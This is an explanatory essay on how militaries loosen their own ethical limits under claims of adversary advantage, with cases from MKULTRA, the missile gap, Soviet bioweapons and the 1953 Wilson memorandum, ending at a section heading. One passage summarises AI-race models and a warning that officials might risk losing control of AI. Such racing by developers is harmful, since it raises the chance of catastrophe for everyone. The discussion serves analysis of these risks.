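# How Militaries Relax Their Own Ethical Limits When an Adversary Is Said to Gain an Advantage

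## What a self-imposed military limit is and who can undo it

A self-imposed military limit is a restriction that a state or its armed forces place on their own conduct. Some limits protect a country's own soldiers, such as a rule against medical experiments without consent. Others protect enemy troops or civilians, such as a promise not to use poison gas first. Governments adopt them for mixed reasons, including law, conscience, discipline, fear of retaliation and the opinion of allies and voters. Because the people bound by a limit, or their superiors, created it, they can often remove it.

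Officials who want to loosen a limit have often argued that an opponent does not observe it and will gain an advantage as a result. This argument is the adversary-advantage claim. Its effect depends a good deal on what kind of document contains the limit, who may grant exceptions, and whether outsiders can examine the programme.

### The legal forms, from weakest to strongest

American limits take seven main forms, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to undo, by how many people outside the military have to agree. Treaties and supplier contracts don't fit this order well, because a party outside the government has a say in them. Below the level of the president, most written limits are rules of a single service or of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since 2025).

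| Form | Who can undo it | What slows them down |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practice | The commanders who follow it | Habit, reputation |
| Service regulation | The head of the service | The regulation's own procedure, until someone amends it |
| Pentagon directive or instruction | The Secretary, or the senior official in charge of the field | Comments from other offices, legal review |
| Executive order | The sitting president | Very little, unless Congress has made it law |
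| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | A public vote |
| Treaty | In recent practice the president, by notice to the other parties | Notice periods, other governments, a disputed role for Congress |
| Supplier contract | Either party, by walking away | The cost of changing supplier |

A commander can end an unwritten practice simply by no longer following it, and there may be no document to show that it existed. A non-binding international pledge is not much harder to abandon, even if it was formally signed. The executive branch claims authority to make such pledges without Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* explains, and the two branches have long disputed how far that authority goes. In the defence act for 2023, Congress required the government to report some of these pledges, but it exempted those based on the legal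 authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

A written regulation is different, because American courts can hold even the official who issued it to its terms until he amends it. In *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that a cabinet secretary had to follow his own rules for security dismissals, although without them he could have dismissed the employee immediately. Five years later, a federal appeals court applied the same principle to the Army in *Roberts v. Vance*. Major Archibald Roberts, a reservist with 18 years and nine months of active service, had given an unauthorised speech attacking public officials, and the Secretary of the Army personally ordered him off active duty. Army regulations required headquarters to screen the case and a board to review it first. Writing for the court, Bazelon (1964) set the Secretary's order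 aside. Roberts could sue because he stood to lose retirement pay. There may be nobody with a similar loss who could sue over a rule on which weapons to fire, and neither decision stops a secretary from amending a regulation before acting.

The Pentagon amends its own rules through a written procedure, set out in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026). The Secretary or Deputy Secretary normally signs a directive, a short document that sets policy or assigns authority. An instruction sets policy within one field and needs only the signature of the senior official who runs that field. The same official can start cancelling it after judging that it has served its purpose. Other offices may object in writing. The office in charge must try to settle the objection, but it may go ahead without agreement if it sets out both sides for whoever approves the change. If a cancellation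 is contested, the general counsel must also find it lawful, and someone at or above the original signer's level must approve it. On the official timetable, a new instruction takes 160 working days after drafting and a cancellation takes 51. Each office must also check its rules every year against the law and "the policies of the current administration". The Secretary can avoid all of this by setting policy in a memorandum.

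Presidents face even fewer obstacles to undoing a limit. In *Executive Orders*, a guide written for Congress, Richards (2021) explains that a president can normally revoke any earlier order immediately and without consulting the other branches, unless Congress has put it into statute. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to post a notice telling workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's order in 2009. One study that Richards cites found that Congress had modified fewer than 4% of executive orders. An order can also achieve little by itself. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an order Obama issued in his first week as president. His administration presented it as the first step in closing the Guantánamo Bay detention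 facility, but the facility was still open when he left office.

When Congress writes an internal policy into law, the executive can no longer drop it alone. The law behind the Roberts case began as such a policy. Defense officials told a House subcommittee in 1955 that the services already kept reservists with 18 years' service until they could retire at 20 years, and Congress made the policy law in 1956. But the statute allowed a release if the Secretary approved it, so the department that Congress was restraining still controlled the exceptions.

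For an American president, a treaty can be easier to leave than a statute. *Withdrawal from International Agreements, & More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2017) quotes the Congressional Research Service as saying that the Constitution "is silent as to how treaties may be terminated", and *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (Mulligan, 2018) describes a long-standing debate between Congress and the executive over the procedure. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress. US courts will also apply a later statute over an earlier treaty, and they cannot enforce many treaty provisions until Congress passes a law to carry them out. In both cases the United States still has a duty to the other parties, so a treaty, unlike a statute, gives foreign governments a right to complain and perhaps a reason to respond in kind.

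When a limit is written into a supplier's contract, a private company controls it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon cancelled the company's contracts, according to a court order reprinted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that bars the military's contractors from using Claude too.

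Hegseth applied the label under two different laws, and courts have split over it. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. In September a Washington appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The company has asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would agree to rehear the case.

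Even the ruling in Anthropic's favour left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses. The appeals court had earlier declined to suspend the label while the case ran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military supply during a conflict. A contractual limit therefore lasts about as long as the military's need for that supplier outweighs its objection to the restriction.

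### Repeal, waiver, exemption, erosion and violation

A military can free itself of a limit without cancelling it. In a hypothetical case, an army bars its doctors from giving a soldier any drug without the soldier's written consent. A battalion is about to start a week of night exercises, and its commander wants every soldier to take an anti-fatigue pill.

In an open repeal, the body with the authority to cancel a limit does so publicly, so anyone who objects knows who is responsible. For example, the Secretary of the Army could publish a notice cancelling the consent rule.

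Or the rule could stay, and the commander could ask for a waiver, which is permission to set a limit aside in a case it covers. The responsible official would sign a paper allowing this battalion to take this pill this week without consent forms. A single paper covering all anti-fatigue drugs in all units would be a blanket approval, and nobody would review the next battalion's request.

An exemption avoids a rule by defining a case as outside it. For example, if the Army's lawyers rule that a pill is a food supplement rather than a drug, the rule requiring consent for drugs doesn't apply, even though the soldiers take the same pill. Officials who grant a waiver at least admit that the rule covers the case, and the waivers can be counted. Exemptions don't show up in a count of departures from the rule.

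A limit can erode without anyone deciding to relax it. For example, the clinic slips the consent form into a stack of twenty papers that recruits sign on arrival, and sergeants let soldiers know that those who refuse will wait a long time for leave. After a year, a signature no longer shows that a soldier consented freely, although the written rule has not changed.

Then there is plain violation. The commander tells the cooks to crush the pills into the coffee and asks nobody.

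In practice, the only difference between a waiver and a violation is sometimes a written authorisation. The regulation in the Roberts case let Army headquarters authorise exceptions for individuals. If headquarters had done so and given reasons, the Secretary would have had a much better defence. Bazelon found no such authorisation in the record and refused to assume that headquarters had granted one without recording it.

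A single document can also contain both exemptions and waivers. In Executive Order 11850 of April 1975, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, President Gerald Ford renounced the first use in war of herbicides, except to control vegetation in and around American bases, and of riot control agents, except in defensive situations to save lives, such as controlling rioting prisoners of war. The version the White House (1975) released also includes a clause that forbids any use of either in war without the president's advance approval. A lawyer who argues that an operation fits one of Ford's exceptions is seeking an exemption, while a general who asks the president for permission to go beyond them is seeking a waiver.

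### Who writes the rule, who grants exceptions and who obeys

Any such rule involves someone who writes it, someone who approves exceptions and someone who has to obey it. Suppose that, in the invented case, the Army's medical research office wrote the consent rule, grants the waivers and runs the trials of the pill. Its staff would be asking themselves for permission. This arrangement has advantages, because they know the drug better than anyone and could decide within an hour in an emergency. But their budget depends on the trial going ahead, and if they decide that the pill is a supplement, nobody else can overrule them.

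The Pentagon's procedure allows something close to this. The official who approves an instruction can also cancel it, and that official's own staff may be among those who must follow it. Two other offices see the draft. The general counsel's lawyers check that it is lawful, but the office in charge need not accept their comments on policy. The inspector general, who is independent by statute, must be given a chance to comment, but if no comment comes, the office in charge need only address its absence in the covering memo. These checks fall short of independent review, meaning scrutiny of the activity itself by people whose careers and budgets do not depend on it.

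Under Ford's order, the president wrote the limit and must approve any exception, while the armed forces obey. An officer who wants to use tear gas in battle has to persuade someone far outside the unit, who will take the political blame if it goes badly. This separation of roles is incomplete, since a president who tires of the requests can revoke the order.

Judge Warren Burger, who agreed with Bazelon in the Roberts case, wrote that the purpose of procedure is to ensure that officials decide "only after calm and orderly deliberation" and not "in haste or under the impact of some unusual episode". He was writing about a troublesome major, but news that an enemy has a new weapon is also an unusual episode, and the people who bring it will usually say there is no time to convene a board.

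The people who must obey a rule also have to know it exists. It is far from certain that they knew about the Wilson memorandum, the Pentagon's secret 1953 rule on human experiments.

### How the cases were chosen, and what the record leaves out

The cases come from four areas in which militaries had accepted a limit and someone later pushed to loosen it: experiments on human subjects, drugs and enhancement for soldiers, chemical agents, and autonomy in weapons, up to the Pentagon's AI orders of 2026. They cover harm to a military's own people, to enemies and to bystanders. They include at least one limit that held, the restraint on battlefield gas in Europe during the Second World War, because studying only failures can mislead. For example, if every eroded limit had a secret approval procedure, we would still need to know whether the surviving limits had one too before drawing a conclusion.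 Interrogation after 2001 and landmine bans after 2022 are used to check any pattern found in the four areas.

The cases all left documents behind, so they are not a random sample. They can show how a limit gives way step by step, but not what share of limits give way.

The records are also uneven. Outsiders usually learn of a failure when an archive opens or a scandal breaks. A limit that held may leave only a refused request, or a proposal that an officer decided not to send, and few people look for those. This makes failure seem more common than it is. Failures that are still secret make it seem less common, and nobody knows which distortion is larger.

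The way a limit is relaxed also affects what record remains. Open repeal leaves a public notice, and a waiver leaves a signed file. An exemption may leave only a confidential legal opinion, and erosion leaves very little until a witness testifies. American law keeps some of these records from the public. Under Department of War procedure, the public cannot read the Secretary's policy memoranda on the Pentagon's website, and releasing one takes special approval. Presidents must publish most executive orders, but Richards notes an exception for orders that affect only federal agencies and their staff, which could include many military limits.

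Most of the opened files are American. Congress has held inquiries, former test subjects have sued, and archivists have declassified records on a scale that Russia and China have not matched. The long list of American failures therefore partly reflects American disclosure, and it cannot show that other militaries kept their limits better. The imbalance also makes claims of an adversary's advantage hard to check. When officials in Washington said that Moscow had already crossed some line, most of the files that could have confirmed or refuted this were held there.

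## The argument from adversary advantage and how often its facts were right

In 1954 a commission under General James Doolittle, which President Eisenhower had asked to examine the CIA, concluded that the United States faced an enemy bent on world domination at any cost. "There are no rules in such a game," the commission wrote, in a passage that Today in Civil Liberties History reproduces. This is the adversary-advantage claim in brief, and it skips several steps. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

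1. The adversary is crossing the line already, or soon will.
2. Crossing it brings a real military advantage.
3. Our own limit is what stops us from matching or countering that advantage.
4. Dropping the limit leaves us better off even after the adversary has responded.
5. The gain outweighs the wrong that the limit exists to prevent.

The first four are factual claims, and the argument holds only if all of them are true. An official who is 80% sure of each, and whose doubts are independent, should be only 41% sure that all four are true.

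The first premise usually depends on intelligence about a closed country, as with recent American claims about biologically enhanced Chinese soldiers. Analysts may know that a laboratory exists without knowing what it makes. Even if the adversary has broken the ethical limit, it may have gained nothing, since governments often spend money on weapons that don't work, and a state that copies such a programme commits the same wrong without gaining an advantage.

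The third premise is easily overlooked. It fails if a permitted defence would do the job, because then the limit isn't holding anyone back. A ban on germ weapons doesn't forbid vaccines, for example, and a ban on drugging prisoners doesn't stop an army from training its own soldiers to resist interrogation. The fourth premise requires a forecast, because an adversary who sees a limit relaxed may drop his own or expand what he was already doing. Intelligence reports can't settle the fifth, which depends on how bad the act is and who suffers it. The people who suffer are often not the ones who gain.

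### A model with numbers

A small model with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on its first and fourth premises. Two states each decide whether to observe a limit, and the table gives the value of each outcome to our side.

| | They restrain | They cross |
|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | 0 | −10 |
| **We cross** | +2 | −6 |

Suppose the adversary crosses with probability 0.3 if we show restraint and 0.9 if we cross. Restraint then yields 0.3 × −10 = −3 on average. Crossing yields (0.9 × −6) + (0.1 × 2) = −5.2, so restraint is better.

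An official who assumes that the adversary will behave the same way whatever we do would use 0.3 in both cases. Crossing then yields (0.3 × −6) + (0.7 × 2) = −0.4, which is better than −3. This official will favour crossing at every level of threat, even zero, because +2 is better than 0 and −6 is better than −10.

Overstating the threat can also change which choice looks better. With the response kept at 0.9, crossing is the better choice only if the chance that the adversary crosses while we restrain ourselves is above 0.52. If the true chance is 0.3 and an intelligence service reports 0.6, an official who reasons correctly from the report will cross, and our side will end up 2.2 points worse off on average than if it had restrained itself.

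More generally, let *p* be the chance that the adversary crosses if we restrain ourselves, and *q* the chance that he crosses if we do. Restraint yields −10*p* and crossing yields 2 − 8*q*, so crossing is better whenever *q* is below 0.25 + 1.25*p*. If *p* is above 0.6, crossing is better for any value of *q*. The formula also helps to explain the appeal of secrecy. If the adversary responds only when he finds out, then in the first example a hidden crossing is better than restraint if the chance of discovery is below about 54%.

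Someone who favours crossing could object that −10 is far too mild for losing a war. If losing is −100 and the response is still at 0.9, crossing is the better choice once the threat exceeds about 5%. But the outcome when both sides cross may also be terrible, and if it is −60 rather than −6, the threshold rises back to about 54%. The choice therefore depends largely on whether crossing protects anyone. If having germ weapons doesn't protect a country's cities from germ attack, the country gains little by matching an enemy that has them.

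### What happens when every side reasons this way

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a formal model of competitors who cut precautions to get ahead. Their example is a race to build the first powerful AI, though they intended the model for other technology races too. Each of *n* teams has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a precaution level *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 1, a team therefore regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

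Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how skilled any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its precautions *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full precautions if that exceeds 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team takes half of the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. If their enmity falls by half, both take full precautions. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80%.

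When both teams halve their precautions, each still has an even chance of winning, but both face more danger. The fourth premise is false here, although each team is acting sensibly given what the other does.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about skill increases the danger. When both teams know both skill levels, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by *e*, so a narrow lead means few precautions. In the same two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to two thirds. The teams in the race model never believe anything false, so this result is compatible with the payoff table, where the harm comes from bad information. A report that a rival is close behind can be just as dangerous whether it is true or false, provided the leader believes it. A true report of a wide lead lets the leader take full precautions.

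The main dispute is over how strongly the adversary responds. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), supporters of a race to artificial general intelligence believe each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence for such a response. Participants in a laboratory game took their opponent's earlier moves into account, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Defence ministers may not behave like players in a game, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

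### Brainwashing, truth drugs and MKULTRA

Governments claimed throughout the Cold War that their adversaries were gaining an advantage. Later evidence makes it possible to check some famous examples, but too few to estimate how often such claims were wrong.

In 1947 the US Navy began testing truth drugs after reports that the Soviets were getting "amazing results" with them. During the Korean War, Americans feared that communist captors could brainwash prisoners. The head of the CIA's medical staff wrote in 1952 that reports of many interrogations showed communists using drugs, electric shock and possibly hypnosis, and that the agency had to take "a more aggressive role". The CIA also heard that Moscow had tried to buy the world's supply of LSD. The Senate Church Committee's *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976) describes these fears, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's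 *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977) reprints the relevant chapter.

At first the CIA mainly wanted to protect its own people from interrogation. In 1952 it moved the work from an office that studied foreign science to one that used special interrogation techniques. In April 1953 Richard Helms, a senior official in the agency's clandestine service, proposed the programme that became MKULTRA. He argued that research on the covert use of drugs could support operations and would prepare the agency for a foe who "might not be as restrained". His wording left open whether the foe was in fact less restrained. The director approved the plan ten days later.

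The surviving files list 149 subprojects. In one early study, researchers gave hallucinogens to prisoners at a centre for drug addicts in Kentucky and paid them with the drugs they were addicted to. Later, undercover narcotics officers working for the CIA gave people LSD without their knowledge. Frank Olson, a civilian employee of the Army, died in a fall from a New York hotel window in 1953, about a week after unknowingly taking LSD at a meeting the CIA had called. To keep the work secret, the CIA waived its normal administrative controls, so its most controversial projects received less internal review than its routine work.

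John Gittinger, a former CIA psychologist, told senators in 1977 that the agency had eventually concluded that captors changed prisoners' behaviour by isolating them and keeping them under long stress and interrogation. By about 1962, he was satisfied that brainwashing with drugs or other exotic methods did not exist. Officials had been right to fear for prisoners, but the second premise was false because there was no secret drug technique to match.

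In 1963 the CIA's inspector general learned of the LSD tests on unwitting people, and his report led the agency to stop them. Helms still relied on the argument from adversary advantage during the discussions, wanting to keep up with enemy methods and "maintain an offensive capability". The inspector general had seen that adversaries might respond to the programme. He listed among the reasons it was so sensitive that public exposure might "stimulate offensive and defensive action in this field" by foreign intelligence services.

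CIA staff destroyed most of the MKULTRA records in 1973 on Helms's orders, so the full number of victims may never be known. The fear that led to secret drugging also led the Air Force, out of concern for prisoners of war, to sponsor much of the research in *The Manipulation of Human Behavior*, a scholarly book about interrogation.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed that it would soon have far more such missiles than the United States. Nobody had to give up an ethical limit to respond to this "missile gap", but it is a useful test of how well American officials could judge what weapons the Soviet Union had.

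In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap, Bird and Bird compare the forecasts in a 1960 intelligence estimate. The Air Force expected 35 Soviet missiles by the middle of that year and about 200 a year later. The Army and Navy expected only a few by mid-1960 and about 50 a year later, and the CIA's figures fell in between. All were too high. By the summer of 1961, satellite photographs and a Soviet colonel spying for the West had shown that very few missiles were operational. The United States was ahead by 1961, and probably had been since 1959.

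Soviet secrecy and boasting each caused part of the error. Adversaries sometimes supply false evidence to look strong. In 1959, for example, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact.

The American services' budget interests also affected the estimates. Bird and Bird find that the Air Force, which stood to get more money if the Soviets had more missiles, exaggerated the most. In a chapter they reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. But the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for funds, so they had a motive to give low figures. CIA and Air Force analysts dismissed those figures partly for that reason, though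 they were the closest to the truth. A service's interest in an estimate is therefore a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is wrong.

Kaplan also shows how careful analysts can still rely on a bad estimate. Strategists at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, had seen forecasts of 500 Soviet missiles. They tested their conclusions against attacks with only 150 or 250 missiles, which they thought was more than reasonable. Almost none of them knew that some intelligence agencies were predicting 50.

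The scare helped critics attack the Eisenhower administration as complacent, and alarm over the Soviet launches led the government to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. Eisenhower himself felt secure in resisting the new alarm after he had an aide investigate the "bomber gap", an earlier scare that had proved unfounded. The aide found that analysts had assumed the Soviets would build a factory they never built.

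### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Fears about Soviet germ weapons were correct. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme months earlier. The programme came to involve 40 to 50 facilities and could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

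In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. According to the National Security Archive, American analysts re-examined satellite images and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound there. In a 1980 paper that the State Department has since published, an intelligence committee judged there was a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department accepted that the accident involved weapons material but dissented because it found too little evidence of current production.

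*The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) later confirmed the source by mapping the victims, most of whom had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site. At least 68 people died. Even the analysts who suspected a weapons programme did not know its full size, which emerged only after scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* explains.

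The United States had renounced germ weapons in 1969, and Soviet intelligence never found an American offensive programme in the next two decades. Between May 1990 and July 1991, after the first defection, British and American leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to end its own programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it. The documents that Hoffman (2010) released show Soviet leaders debating how to keep up the cover story. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed. American restraint did not end the Soviet cheating, and protest worked slowly at best, but the cheating did not make an American germ arsenal necessary.

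The Soviet version of the claim was false. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that KGB officers told weapons scientists that the United States was still developing germ weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, feared that Soviet biology was falling behind. He is supposed to have said that Party leaders would not pay for ten medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." He probably won support by warning that the Pentagon would turn genetic engineering into weapons.

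American agencies may have made this worse. Leitenberg describes how the FBI and the Army used a double agent until mid-1971 to tell Moscow that a secret American programme had continued after the 1969 renunciation. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) summarises a joint history in which Leitenberg and Zilinskas argue that a false belief about American production may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Nobody has shown that the double agent caused the expansion. Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, but papers written so long afterwards might not mention it anyway.

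In the payoff model, Soviet leaders who expected the Americans to cheat regardless would put the chance of American crossing at 0.9 in both cases. Restraint would then yield −9 and crossing −5.2. The treaty did little to change their minds, because Soviet and American negotiators had removed the on-site inspections in Britain's draft, and without them Soviet leaders couldn't check whether the Americans were keeping their promise.

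The Soviet Union also gained less than it might have hoped. Its delivery systems could reach Europe and Alaska but not the rest of the United States, and the people known to have died at Sverdlovsk were Soviet citizens.

### When the argument is sound

These cases also help a defender of the claim, because they show that proof about a secretive enemy can take twenty years to arrive. A government that waits for it may lose a war first. If the adversary has already crossed the limit and would continue whatever we did, we have little reason to fear its response. If crossing the limit also protects people in a way that no permitted defence can, all four factual premises may hold. The defender can add that the errors about truth drugs and missiles are much easier to see now than in 1953 or 1960, and that planning for the worst is prudent.

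Planning for the worst doesn't always favour crossing an ethical limit, though. Crossing it is the riskier choice if doing so provokes an adversary who would otherwise have held back. A frightened government can also pay for better intelligence, as the United States did with its satellites, or for defences that its limits allow. Helms's justification for MKULTRA was far too weak. He did not show that an enemy drug technique worked, or that protecting American agents required giving LSD to strangers.

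### Reciprocity, emergency and comparison

Some people who would loosen a limit see it as a bargain that stops binding one side once the other breaks it, and don't rely on calculation. In 1938 the Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said that his country still adhered to the ban on gas and germ warfare but was "fully prepared" to use both against an enemy who used them first. Such a threat can help preserve a bargain. It works less well as a justification when the victims were never part of the bargain, as with Americans who unknowingly swallowed LSD and had made no agreement with Moscow.

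Nagel's 1972 essay *War and Massacre* rejects the idea that limits in war are only conventions or bind only because they are useful. If the essay is right, an enemy's breach doesn't automatically cancel those limits. The difficult case for this view is when keeping a limit would mean destruction.

The philosopher Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) argues that in a "supreme emergency" a state may override even the rule against attacking civilians, but only if the danger is both imminent and exceptional, as a Nazi victory would have been. Walzer thought this might excuse Britain's bombing of German cities while the country had no other way to strike back, but not the bombing that continued after the danger had passed. The possibility that an enemy will be less restrained doesn't meet this standard. One CIA officer later recalled that his colleagues had been "literally terrified"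 by LSD, and this may well be true. But frightened officials are poor judges of whether a danger is imminent, which is a problem for Walzer's test as well as for the CIA's reasoning.

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people with ordinary moral standards come to set them aside. One way is "advantageous comparison", in which someone makes an act seem minor by comparing it with something worse. In surveys of schoolchildren, Bandura and his colleagues found that those who accepted more excuses of this and similar kinds tended to be more aggressive. This correlation doesn't isolate the effect of comparison, and it doesn't refute the adversary-advantage claim, since the adversary may really be worse. But it suggests that people who have just heard about an enemy's cruelty will find their own limits easier to give up. In 1952, the CIA's medical chief described his agency's restraint as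 "our apparent laxity" when comparing it with communist interrogators.

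## Human experiments under a secret rule, 1953 to 1975

On 26 February 1953 the US Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, signed a rule on human experiments that was stricter than those most civilian hospitals followed at the time. It required each subject's written consent and a service secretary's approval for every experiment. Over the next two decades Army doctors gave nerve agents, LSD and other drugs to thousands of soldiers, many of whom had little idea what they had agreed to take. The rule lost its effect through a series of small rulings about which tests it covered and how much detail an approval needed, though nobody repealed it in those years.

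### Immunity for Unit 731

Before the Pentagon had such a rule, American officials had to decide what to do with the results of experiments they would not have run themselves. Unit 731, a biological warfare unit of the Japanese army in occupied Manchuria, infected prisoners with diseases, cut some of them open alive and, by the usual estimate, killed at least 3,000 people. In early 1947 the Soviet Union asked to question its commander, Shiro Ishii, who was in American-occupied Japan. General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, advised Washington that the Japanese would probably say more if their answers were not used in war crimes trials. In August an interdepartmental committee agreed that the data mattered more to national security than a prosecution did, and that a trial would reveal the data to every other country. State Department officials feared that a formal promise of immunity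 might embarrass the United States later, but Ishii never stood trial.

That December, Edwin Hill, a scientist from the Army's biological warfare laboratory, reported that Americans could not have obtained such information themselves "because of scruples attached to human experimentation". The United States kept its own limit on human experiments but acquired the results of Japanese experiments conducted without one. The argument about keeping the data from Moscow was weaker than it seemed, because the Soviet army had captured members of the unit. A Soviet court tried twelve Japanese servicemen at Khabarovsk in 1949.

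Also in August 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted German doctors of murdering and torturing prisoners in the name of medicine. Their judgment set out ten conditions for human experiments, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first is that subjects must consent voluntarily, understanding the risks and free to refuse. Others require that researchers test on animals first, that qualified scientists run the experiment, and that subjects be free to stop.

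### The nuclear aircraft and its crew

The Pentagon began to debate a rule of its own because the Air Force wanted a nuclear-powered aircraft and nobody knew how much radiation the crew could stand. The Department of Defense's *Report on Search for Human Radiation Experiment Records 1944-1994* (1997) records that the project's medical advisers recommended experiments on volunteers in April 1949. They argued that animal species respond differently to radiation and that a patient's reaction is hard to separate from the illness. Nobody had measured the doses at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The advisers accepted three conditions that the American Medical Association had adopted in 1946: consent, earlier tests on animals and proper medical supervision.

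Committees passed the proposal back and forth for a year and a half. One endorsed it, withdrew its support after learning that doctors at the civilian Atomic Energy Commission opposed it, and then endorsed human experiments again "if necessary". The Navy was in favour, and the Army preferred to start with one or two cancer patients who needed intense radiation anyway. The Air Force wanted the aircraft, but its Surgeon General did not want the armed services to run the experiments. In November 1950 an Army general, James Cooney, proposed irradiating 200 service volunteers at doses he presumed low and safe, and the commission's advisers turned him down. That month Joseph Hamilton, a researcher who had helped inject patients with plutonium, warned the commission that such work would have "a little of the Buchenwald touch".

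So this limit held, at least for healthy volunteers. But from 1951 the Air Force paid a Houston cancer hospital to test the mental and physical skills of patients receiving radiation treatment. It wrote in its project description that "top military authority" had forbidden direct experiments and that, since the need was pressing, the service should use patients. The Air Force did not pay for the radiation itself. If doctors chose each dose purely for the patient's benefit, the Air Force was only collecting information that would otherwise have been lost. If its interest influenced the doses, it was getting round the refusal by using sick people.

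### What the Wilson memorandum required

By 1952 the main concern had shifted from radiation to biological and chemical warfare. According to the Department of Defense, officials wanted a policy chiefly because they suspected that the Soviet Union was advancing in both fields. That suspicion therefore helped to produce the rule. The memorandum permitted human experiments as well as limiting them, and it opened by describing human subjects as "the only feasible means" of realistically developing defences.

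Stephen Jackson, a Pentagon lawyer, proposed the Nuremberg Code as its basis. Anna Rosenberg, the assistant secretary for manpower, asked for consent in writing before a witness. Officials held the draft until the new Eisenhower administration took office, and Wilson signed it a month later. Its main requirements were these:

- The subject had to consent in writing, before a witness, after learning the experiment's nature, duration, purpose, methods, hazards and possible effects on health.
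- Whoever ran the experiment was personally responsible for the quality of that consent and could not delegate the duty.
- Nobody could run an experiment if there was reason beforehand to expect death or disabling injury.
- The subject could stop the experiment on reaching a state in which going on seemed impossible.
- Prisoners of war could not be subjects under any circumstances.
- The secretary of the service had to approve each experiment, and the person in charge of it, in writing, and inform the Secretary of Defense.

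Wilson's memorandum was stricter in places than the Nuremberg Code. It required signatures and approval by a senior official, which the Code doesn't mention, and it dropped the Code's possible exception for deadly experiments in which the doctors themselves serve as subjects. But it applied only to research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare.

The memorandum was also Top Secret, like other Pentagon papers on those weapons. Wilson sent it to the three service secretaries, with copies to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pentagon's research board. The next day an official of that board asked to copy it for five committees that dealt with human research, and Wilson's office refused. The Army passed it to at least seven offices, and a biochemist's memorandum from May shows that the policy had reached some researchers. The Secretary of the Army asked for a review of whether the classification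 could be lowered. In the Air Force, the memorandum is known to have reached only six headquarters offices. No record shows that the Secretary of the Navy passed it down, but the Navy needed it less because research on service personnel had required the secretary's personal approval since 1943, and the Navy's medical manual had included a rule on voluntary participation since 1951.

Soldiers weren't cleared to read the rule, so they could hardly insist on it. The Pentagon declassified the memorandum on 22 August 1975, seventeen days before the Army testified to Congress about giving soldiers LSD.

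### How the Army narrowed the rule

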